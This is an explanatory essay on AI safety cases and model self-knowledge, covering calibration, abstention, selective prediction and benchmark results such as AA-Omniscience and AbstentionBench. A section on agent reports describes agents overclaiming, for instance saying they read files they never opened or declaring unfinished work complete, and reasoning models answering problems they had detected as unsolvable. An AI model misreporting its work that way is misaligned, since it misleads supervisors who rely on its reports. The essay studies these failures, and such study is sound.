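# Should safety cases treat the limits of an AI model's self-knowledge as fixed or improvable?

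## What self-knowledge is and where a safety case depends on it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated way. Engineers first wrote safety cases for nuclear plants and later for oil platforms, and since 2024 researchers and AI companies have been adapting the practice to AI models. Many of these newer arguments rely on a model's self-knowledge, meaning its ability to tell what it knows, what it can do and when it is likely to be wrong. If a model notices a likely mistake in time, it can stop or hand over to a person, so the overall system may be safe even though the model makes mistakes. How far a safety case can rely on this ability depends partly on whether its limits are permanent or will shrink as models improve.

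A medical pilot in Utah shows how a safety case depends on self-knowledge. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has run an AI system there that renews existing prescriptions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the system checks the patient's identity and prescription and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy, or refers the case to a physician if clinical complexity passes a set threshold, information conflicts, or the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes this as a design that escalates uncertain cases.

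Supervision loosens in stages. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they check renewals after they have gone to the pharmacy, and then they review only a monthly sample of 5 to 10%. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. At the last stage, a request that needed a doctor but that the software wrongly classed as routine will usually go through unless the pharmacist or the patient objects. A rule against renewing any medicine not on the approved list requires no self-knowledge, because it works however poor the software's judgment is. But no list can cover the patient whose case is harder than it looks, and there safety depends on the system spotting the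 cases it might get wrong.

### Calibration, discrimination and the cost of declining

To measure self-knowledge, researchers attach a confidence score to each answer and compare the scores with the outcomes. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of software that reads retina scans. If the software is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans it marks as 80% likely to show disease do show it. A doctor can then treat a patient with a 30% chance of disease differently from one with a 0.1% chance, although neither scan would count as "likely diseased".

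*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high confidence is on average. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Ties count as half a win. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

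A model can have either property without the other. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, imagine a model that puts 60% confidence on every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) shows this case and its reverse with only two answers. The table below does the same with ten answers and adds a third invented model between these extremes.

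| Answer | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | right | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | right | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | right | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | right | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| 7 | wrong | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | wrong | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | wrong | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| **AUROC** | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |

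Model A is calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for finding errors. Model B ranks every right answer above every wrong one but is poorly calibrated. All the answers it gives at 80% confidence are wrong, and its average confidence is 86% when only 60% of its answers are correct. Model C is calibrated at both of its confidence levels (four of five right at 80%, two of five at 40%) and separates right answers from wrong ones moderately well. Its six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher score in 2, and the scores tie in 10. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

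A system puts such scores to work by declining whenever confidence falls below some threshold $t$. Two further quantities describe the result. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the system answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those it answers:

$$\text{coverage}(t)=\frac{\text{answers with confidence}\ \ge t}{\text{all cases}},\qquad \text{selective risk}(t)=\frac{\text{wrong answers with confidence}\ \ge t}{\text{answers with confidence}\ \ge t}$$

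Model A can only answer every case, with a selective risk of 40%, or answer none. With a threshold of 85%, Model B answers six cases and gets none wrong. But if a developer treats Model B's confidence scores as accurate probabilities and sets the threshold at 75%, expecting at most one error in four, the model answers all ten cases and gets four wrong. With a threshold of 50%, Model C has a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 20%, and it withholds two correct answers.

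Model B's fault is much easier to repair than Model A's. Given a sample of checked answers, a developer can rescale Model B's scores to match observed success rates, which is called recalibration. This leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Rescaling can't help Model A, because its ten equal scores would stay equal. Fixing it requires information that distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) judges confidence signals by AUROC because the confidence that models report is often on the wrong scale. AUROC is still not enough for a safety case, because it summarizes performance over every possible threshold, while the deployed system will use only one. The selective risk at that threshold is what matters to the patient.

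Selective risk can also fall without any improvement in self-knowledge. Yona and colleagues distinguish between expanding what a model knows and improving its awareness of where that knowledge ends. If a successor to Model A got nine answers in ten right and assigned 90% confidence to each, its error rate would drop from 40% to 10%. That would be a real gain in safety on these questions, but its AUROC would still be 0.5.

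### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) identifies four components of a safety case: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose systems. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, so gaps in the evidence count against the developer.

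Authors often lay the argument out as a tree. A top claim at the root branches into sub-claims that together imply it, and evidence supports the claims at the tips. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the top claim that deploying a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Its two sub-claims are that the system would not give any extra help to attackers who use conventional methods and that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

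A safety case for a prescription assistant might claim that automated renewal poses no unacceptable risk to patients. It would support this with sub-claims that the system rarely approves a renewal a physician would refuse, that physicians deal properly with the renewals it refers to them, and that future patients resemble those in the trial. The first sub-claim is about selective risk. The evidence for it would include how often physicians agreed with the system during the trial. But even if they agreed with all of the first 250 decisions, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

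A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a step in the argument, and Barrett and colleagues describe three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a batch of approved renewals that a physician would have stopped. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as the possibility that the reviewing doctors approved renewals without properly checking them. An undercutting defeater is a reason that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim, for instance because early patients were healthier than later ones. The actual pilot has already produced one possible defeater. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, outside testers found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, though the office judged that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit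 the likelihood of harm to typical users. Whoever writes the safety case must either answer each defeater or record it as remaining doubt and argue that the doubt is tolerable.

Small doubts about the components of a safety case add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues found that in a fragment with seven components, 95% confidence in the overall claim required about 99.3% confidence in each. A sub-claim about self-knowledge would have to meet a similar standard if the rest of the argument depended on it.

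Safety cases come from industries where one failure can kill many people. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces them to Britain's Nuclear Installations Act of 1965, which required plants to have a licence. One of the standard licence conditions was an adequate safety case. After an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and dioxin was released at Seveso, Italy, in 1976, European rules and then British rules in 1984 made manufacturers assess their own major hazards in writing. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 men in 1988 and Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases for every installation. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992), Barrell, who ran the new offshore regulator, stressed that chemical plants only had to supply certain information under the 1984 rules, while an offshore operator had to demonstrate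 that its arrangements were adequate, and the regulator had to accept or refuse the demonstration.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, and that critics think they create false assurance. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in the older industries, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers tend to argue for safety at release, whereas a traditional safety case runs from early design until the system is retired. An author who starts before release can ask for the training to change, instead of having to accept the model's self-knowledge as it is.

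### Where self-knowledge enters the argument

The simplest use of self-knowledge is abstention, in which the system declines a request because an error is likely. For example, when Doctronic's system cannot identify the patient or read the prescription, it tells the user that it cannot help and gives an address for technical support. This avoids a wrong renewal, but it also means the system handles fewer renewals.

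A system may instead ask for help by abstaining under a stated tolerance for risk and passing the case on. Researchers call this *selective prediction*, and the idea goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists consulting a human expert, using a more powerful model and collecting more data as possible next steps. The safety case then needs a further sub-claim that the recipient handles referred cases well, and human review has its own limits. The safety case also depends more on coverage, the share of cases the system handles itself, because a system that refers half its cases can overwhelm the specialists it relies on.

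Self-knowledge also matters once the work is finished. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by running software tools, usually end with a report, which a supervisor may read without checking the work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) say that an agent *overclaims* when its final response includes a claim about what it did or how much it completed that evidence in its own context contradicts. For example, an agent overclaims if it says it read a file that it never opened. The definition applies regardless of the agent's intent or how well the work turned out.

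A bad report can have causes other than poor self-knowledge. When the agent's own record shows that it never opened the file, it had the information to report accurately, and the fault may lie in honesty or attention. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes cases closer to misjudgment. One agent changed a web form, saw the software build without errors and announced that all changes were in place, but other controls on the same page still had the old text boxes. Another said that a program would start without hanging, although its test had never exercised the program's actual services. Both agents were overconfident about their own success, treating a partial check as a complete one. A safety case that relies on reports needs separate evidence that the model judges its work correctly and that it reports that judgment truthfully.

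### What "fixed" and "improvable" can mean

People who call the limits of self-knowledge fixed may be making any of three claims. The strongest is that the limits are **fixed in principle**. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to separate truths from errors perfectly. Rudner and Toner similarly argue that AI systems may never "know what they don't know" with complete certainty, because inputs in use can differ from those in training and testing (a *distribution shift*) and nobody can list all the differences in advance. Both claims concern perfect self-knowledge, so they are compatible with a great deal of improvement, and neither implies that today's models are near the limit.

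Limits may also be **fixed for one trained model once it is frozen**. The numbers that determine a model's behavior don't change after training unless someone trains it again, so a safety case for that version can treat its measured self-knowledge as a property of the product. Traditional safety cases assume this stability. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI applications often break the assumption, because they run on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. New prompts or surrounding software can also change behavior, even when the model itself doesn't change. Buhl and colleagues therefore include a margin for expected capability gains in their sketch of a safety case, and call for a new case once the system has used up that margin.

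The weakest claim treats the limits as **fixed as a cautious assumption**. The safety case's author takes no position on what future models will manage, but gives no credit for self-knowledge that nobody has demonstrated. This follows from presuming a system unsafe until shown otherwise. The assumption can be the right one to make even if it turns out to be false, though it may then hold back a system that would have been safe. It is one of several ways to write the claim.

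"Improvable" is just as loose, and can mean three things. Improvement **by scale** means that models get better at judging themselves as they grow and use more data and computation, without anyone targeting the skill. The evidence would be a trend across models, and applying it to the next model is a forecast. Improvement **by training** means that developers target the skill directly, for instance by rewarding a model when its stated confidence matches its results. An experiment on one model can show that this works, but the gain may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs. Improvement by **an estimator outside the model** means that a separate procedure scores how likely an answer is to be right. Rudner and Toner give the example of an ensemble, in which several models answer the same question and disagreement among them is a sign that the answer may be wrong. The original model learns nothing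 about itself this way, but that may not matter, because the safety case is about the whole system.

Several of these claims can be true together. A frozen model's own judgment can be fixed while an outside estimator improves the system around it, and a skill that can never be perfect can still improve with training. The answer may also differ between components of self-knowledge. Developers can reward a model for declining to answer, whereas predicting success on a long task requires estimating an outcome that has not happened yet. Introspection means reporting an internal state in a way that depends on that state, so the state must have some way to affect the report. Noticing unfamiliar inputs means comparing them with the training data, and a model could do this well but still overrate itself on familiar questions.

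## Declining to answer: how it works and how much it has improved

Abstention is the easiest part of self-knowledge to measure, because every question ends in a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. But fewer wrong answers do not necessarily mean that a model has become better at recognizing its own errors, because errors also fall when it simply declines more often or learns more facts.

### From an answer to a decision

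In selective prediction, the model first produces a candidate answer. A confidence estimator, which can be any scoring procedure, then rates how likely the answer is to be right. The system compares this score with a threshold and releases or withholds the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this selective answering in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, and stress that the decision is made outside the model, where a developer can adjust it.

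Where to put the threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points and declining earns nothing. An answer with probability $p$ of being right is then worth $p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only if

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, use the term "Chow's threshold" for the confidence above which a system should answer rather than abstain. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty is nine times the reward, it should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. The rule assumes that the system's confidence scores are calibrated.

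A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold falls. The curves for the three invented models from the previous section all end at 40%, the models' error rate when they answer everything. Model A's curve is flat because declining at random doesn't change its selective risk. A lower curve is better, and Model B's is the lowest. Researchers often summarize a curve by the area under it. They can also compare two systems fairly by checking which makes fewer errors at the same coverage.

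### Where the confidence score comes from

Zhang and colleagues tested four common estimators. The one that needs the least computation uses **token probability**. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to each, and this estimator scores the final answer by the average log-probability of its tokens. The score partly reflects how predictable the wording is, which is not quite the same as whether the answer is true.

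Another estimator, **P(True)**, uses a fresh prompt that shows the model the question and its proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability the model gives to "True" divided by its combined probability for "True" and "False".

**Semantic entropy** measures agreement across repeated attempts. Zhang and colleagues drew ten more responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, putting two answers together only if each implied the other. If a share $p_c$ of the responses falls in group $c$, the entropy is

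$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

Ten matching answers give an entropy of 0. A split of seven, two and one gives about 0.80, and ten different answers give about 2.30. The method treats low entropy as high confidence. It takes a lot of compute because it needs many extra responses, and it can't catch a mistake that the model makes the same way every time.

The last estimator is a **probe**, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Zhang and colleagues fitted theirs to the activations at the end of each response, using answers already marked right or wrong. A probe takes little compute to run, but fitting one requires marked answers and access to the model's activations, and most customers of a commercial model don't have that access.

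The choice of estimator matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues tested three of the four on three models and three sets of factual questions, at the same coverage each time, and measured the share of withheld answers that were wrong. The average was 59.5% for token probability, 74.8% for P(True) and 84.6% for semantic entropy. When the model Qwen2.5-7B answered the trivia set TriviaQA, about 40% of all its answers were wrong, so about the same share of answers withheld at random would have been wrong. On those same answers, token probability scored 43.8%, barely better than chance, and semantic entropy scored 86.8%.

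Training can improve an estimator further. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) sampled 8,000 answers from the open model Qwen3-14B, marked them automatically, and trained a separate scorer to predict the marks. They compared it with the model's own recalibrated P(True) score on identical candidate answers to new TriviaQA questions. The trained scorer raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Loosening a threshold normally raises both coverage and selective risk. Here coverage rose while risk fell on the same answers, so the scorer must have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

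The gain did not carry over well to a second question set, NQ-Open. The scorer still beat the P(True) filter there, but under a scoring rule that penalized errors, it did worse than a system that never answers. Terven and colleagues had calibrated the scorer only on TriviaQA. A safety case could therefore cite the improvement for questions like those in TriviaQA, but would need new evidence for others.

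### Teaching the model to say "I don't know"

The alternative to an outside scorer is to train the model itself to decline. An early method, R-Tuning, finds the training questions a model gets wrong and fine-tunes it to add that it is unsure when answering similar questions. A later method, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. A right answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR* that under these rewards, answering earns more on average than declining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever the mix of easy and hard questions.

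A perfectly rational learner facing such rewards would decline exactly the questions below the threshold. Che and colleagues proved that the usual training methods can instead push a model toward declining every question. During training, the model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is an internal quantity that training adjusts and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Every adjustment to $v$ is proportional to the curve's slope, which shrinks toward zero as the model answers less often.

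Developers normally rely on a penalty for drifting away from the original model to prevent such extremes. Che and colleagues showed that the same shrinking slope weakens this penalty's effect. Suppose the model starts out answering nearly everything and has a negative average reward. Training then lowers $v$ for many questions at once, including some that the model can answer. As refusals increase, the reward and the penalty both become too weak to reverse the trend. Average reward rises toward zero throughout, so the training record looks like progress while coverage collapses.

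The proof requires that answering everything loses points on average and that the questions share the machinery that decides whether to answer. Che and colleagues also saw the effect in practice. Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had stopped answering questions that it could still solve. A single run on a 7-billion-parameter model eventually escaped the effect, as their theory predicted. They also found that a popular way of normalizing rewards can erase the developer's chosen penalty once answers become rare. With $\lambda=4.5$, the intended threshold is 82%, but training with this normalization lowers it to 50%. They propose making the model answer every time and report its confidence, and applying the threshold only once the system is in use.

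Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of the problem, in which models got stuck at one answer rate. They retrained TruthRL models with three different rewards for declining, and the answer rate varied by less than 5 percentage points across these rewards in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. In a wider test on one model, raising the reward for declining from −1, the same as for a wrong answer, to −0.9 cut the answer rate abruptly, and further increases made little difference.

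An outside estimator can make such a model decline more often, but it can't restore coverage, because the model produces no candidate answer to release when it declines a question. If a prescription assistant trained this way exceeded a safety case's limit on selective risk, its developer might have to retrain it without knowing what the new coverage would be. With selective answering, the developer could raise the threshold and test again.

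### What abstention training adds

Even so, TruthRL made fewer errors than selective answering when both started from the same model and answered the same share of questions. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues split the error rate into parts. Let $r_0$ be the share of questions the original model gets wrong when it answers everything, and $c$ the coverage afterwards. Training can remove an error by correcting the answer, and declining can remove one by withholding it. Counting the errors that remain and dividing by the number of questions answered gives an exact formula for selective risk:

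$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

*Answering ability*, $G_{\text{ans}}$, is the number of wrong answers that became right minus the number of right answers that became wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. It is zero for selective answering, which does not change the model's answers. *Distinguishing ability*, $G_{\text{dis}}$, is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

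For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, coverage was 72.7% and $r_0$ works out at 39.8%, so the first term is 54.7%. TruthRL had an answering ability of 6.1% and a distinguishing ability of 86.2%, which gives a selective risk of 54.7 − 6.1 − 32.4 = 16.2%. Selective answering with semantic entropy had an answering ability of 0% and a distinguishing ability of 86.8%, which gives a selective risk of 54.7 − 0 − 32.6 = 22.1%. TruthRL made fewer errors because its answers were better, although it was very slightly worse at choosing which answers to withhold.

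The averages over all nine combinations show the same pattern. Distinguishing ability averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for semantic entropy, while TruthRL's answering ability was positive in every combination and averaged 5.1%. The distinguishing scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are and are not AUROC values. On PopQA, a harder set, Qwen2.5-7B initially got about 80% of the questions wrong, so withholding answers at random would have scored about 80%. The comparison between methods is still valid because both were tested on the same questions at the same coverage.

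If abstention training helps mainly by improving answers, a developer could train for accuracy alone and let a separate estimator decide when to decline. Zhang and colleagues tested this combination, using a probe as the estimator. The combination's selective risk averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's across 27 comparisons, and it did better in 17 of them. The average advantage came from the one reasoning model tested, which was trained to write out long working before answering. On the other two models, the combination was slightly worse on average. It still had an adjustable threshold, which TruthRL lacks.

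Accuracy training raised accuracy in every combination, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but on Llama-3.1-8B it often lowered the AUROC of token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy. The probe held up better because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training. A safety case's evidence about an estimator may therefore no longer hold after the developer retrains the model, even if the new model gives better answers. All three models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and answered short factual questions. Zhang and colleagues leave larger models and longer tasks to future work.

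### What the AA-Omniscience record shows

The longest public record for the strongest commercial models comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the company Artificial Analysis. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models had no search or other tools and were told to answer only if confident. The benchmark's main index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Declining counts as zero, so by Chow's rule a model does best by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Most medical uses would call for a much stricter standard.

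In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-6 Astra first, with 44. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gave the top score in November 2026 as 54, by Gemini 4 Carbon.

The scores before and after the last step differ by ten points, but they are not directly comparable because the questions changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company dropped the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected others. Most models score lower on the new set, although Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46.

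Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are wrong. It is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partial}+\text{declined}}$$

The hallucination rate therefore measures how often a model that fails to give the right answer gives a wrong one instead. In the last listing for the original questions, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model can score this well without knowing much. If it answered 3% of the questions correctly, 1% incorrectly and declined the rest, its hallucination rate would be about 1%, but a quarter of its answers would be wrong.

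Selective risk and coverage are more useful for a safety case, and both can be estimated from the published figures. Artificial Analysis at one point listed GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, with 57% accuracy and an index of 20, which implies that it answered 37% of the questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate was therefore 86% (37/43, where 43 is the percentage of questions it did not get right). Its coverage, the share of questions it attempted, was 94% (57 + 37). Its selective risk, the share of those attempts that were wrong, was about 39% (37/94).

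Gemini 4 Carbon has a published index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If its accuracy is $A$, then $A-0.11(1-A)=0.54$, which means it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. It attempted about 63% of the questions and was wrong on about 7% of those. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below.

| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Hallucination rate |
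|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | original | 36% | 31% | 67% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | original | 57% | 37% | 94% | 39% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67% | 24% | 91% | 26% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 90% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 63% | 7% | 11% |

Rounding in the published figures could shift coverage and selective risk by a point or two. The estimates also exclude partial answers, so true coverage is somewhat higher.

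Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, the share of answers that were wrong (selective risk) fell from 46% to 26% on the original questions, even though the newer model answered more of them. But when the newer model lacked the right answer, it was more likely than the older one to give a wrong answer instead of declining. This suggests that most of the improvement came from knowing more, with little sign that the model got better at deciding when to decline.

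Gemini 4 Carbon's low selective risk is harder to interpret. On the same questions, Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong three times as often when it answered, but it also answered far more of them. If Claude Fable 5.1 had answered only the 63% of questions on which it was most confident, its selective risk could have been anywhere from zero, if its confidence separated right from wrong perfectly (it can answer 68% correctly), to 24%, if its confidence were uninformative. GPT-5.5, held to 63% coverage on the older questions, could have had a selective risk anywhere from about 10% to 39%. There is only one data point for each model, and only a full risk-coverage curve would show whether Gemini 4 Carbon is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones or just applies a stricter threshold.

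Gemini 4 Carbon could not have reached a selective risk of 7% by declining at random. Random declining leaves selective risk unchanged, so the model would have had to know about 93% of the answers, and no model has scored above 68% on these questions. Gemini 4 Carbon must therefore be fairly good at telling which questions it can answer, though the figures can't show whether it is better at this than earlier models.

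### Questions that have no answer

Every AA-Omniscience question has a correct answer that a model may or may not know. Real users also ask questions that nobody could answer as they stand. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give at a set dose per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. A good response points out that the weight is missing or asks for it.

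AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack necessary details or rest on a false premise, while others have answers that are unknown, out of date or a matter of opinion. Kirichenko and colleagues created some of the math and science questions by deleting the information needed to solve ordinary problems. They tested 20 models and used another model to judge whether each response counted as abstaining. Its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Their main measure was *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

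Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of well-known unknowns to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference across Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Training for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, even on math and science, when Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. Letting a reasoning model think at greater length raised its accuracy but generally did not help it abstain, and sometimes made it abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers teaches models to be definite. The models often expressed doubts in their written reasoning that they left out of the final answer. Adding a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that described when to abstain raised recall without causing many more needless refusals.

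The doubts in the reasoning suggest that some models detect the problem and answer anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested this on five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models unsolvable math problems and explicitly told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models did so on only 17% to 54% of the problems. Probes on their internal activations still distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones, in most cases with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. When Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and asked why the problem had no solution, the models often gave a correct explanation.

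Liu and colleagues then used the probes to monitor the models' reasoning and steer them toward abstaining when a problem looked unsolvable. Abstention rose to between 61% and 78%, and accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most about 2.5 points. Many of these models' failures came from not acting on information they already had. That should be easier to fix than missing information, though a probe that misjudges up to one problem in five would still let many errors through.

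Later results also suggest that training can change how models abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a reward for shorter reasoning also improves abstention on questions that lack details. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a single training example can change when a reasoning model abstains. If abstention changes that easily, a developer who retrains a model for another purpose should measure it again.

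Pan and colleagues reran AbstentionBench in May 2026 with three commercial models. The table shows recall on four of the benchmark's datasets, as listed on Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* (2026) and the same site's pages for *FreshQA*, *QAQA* and *BB Known Unk*.

| Type of question | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown to anyone | 96% | 100% | 83% |
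| Unsolvable math problem | 68% | 62% | 62% |
| False premise | 59% | 56% | 67% |
| Answer out of date | 36% | 73% | 20% |

These models still failed to decline about a third or more of the unsolvable math problems. But they declined none of the solvable ones, so they could probably decline more readily without turning down many problems they could solve. The figures for out-of-date answers are a less reliable measure of self-knowledge. A question counts as unanswerable there if its answer changed after the models' training data ended, and a newer model may have learned the updated answer.

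*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight more recent models on a narrower task. It gave them multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one and measured how much more often they abstained. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each. The small average increase may partly reflect ignorance, since a model that doesn't know the right answer can't notice that it is missing.

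## Predicting one's own success: do larger and newer models do it better?

A model deciding whether to decline a question judges a single answer, but an agent taking on a long task has to judge its chances of success before it starts and again as it works, because a failed attempt costs money and can do damage. If this ability improved reliably with model size, someone writing a safety case could expect each new model to predict its own success better than the last.

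In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked language models how likely their own answers were to be correct, the approach behind the P(True) estimator. According to *Certainty robustness* (2026), the work found that sufficiently large models could predict to some extent when they were right and when they were mistaken. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that this depended on asking in the right format. Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Because larger models also get more answers right, it is easy to mistake their higher accuracy for the better self-knowledge one might expect them to have.

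### Separating self-knowledge from accuracy

An overconfident model can become well calibrated just by getting more answers right, until its success rate matches its confidence. But if it gives every answer the same confidence, as Model A did, its AUROC stays at 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

AUROC can mislead too. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right, all at 90% confidence. Of its four wrong answers, two are at 90% and two at 50%, so its AUROC is 0.75. If a successor keeps the same confidence scores but corrects the two wrong answers given at 90%, AUROC rises to 1. If it instead corrects the two given at 50%, AUROC falls to 0.375, which is worse than chance. Both successors answer eight questions correctly with identical confidence scores, so their AUROCs differ only because different errors remain. The first successor is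 safer on these ten questions, since a confidence threshold would catch both remaining errors, but it has shown no new skill at judging its own answers that would help it on other questions.

Psychologists met the same problem when they studied how well people judge their own performance, and they dealt with it using *signal detection theory*. The theory separates the *type-1* task, which is answering the question, from the *type-2* task, which is judging whether the answer is right. For a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has condition X or condition Y, it measures type-1 skill as

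$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of X cases that the observer calls X, $F$ is the share of Y cases that the observer calls X, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. An observer who guesses has a $d'$ of 0.

Type-2 $d'$ uses the same formula with different rates. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) defines $H$ as the share of right answers that the model vouches for, and $F$ as the share of wrong answers that it vouches for. A model that vouches for 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones has a type-2 $d'$ of $0.84+0.25$, or about 1.1.

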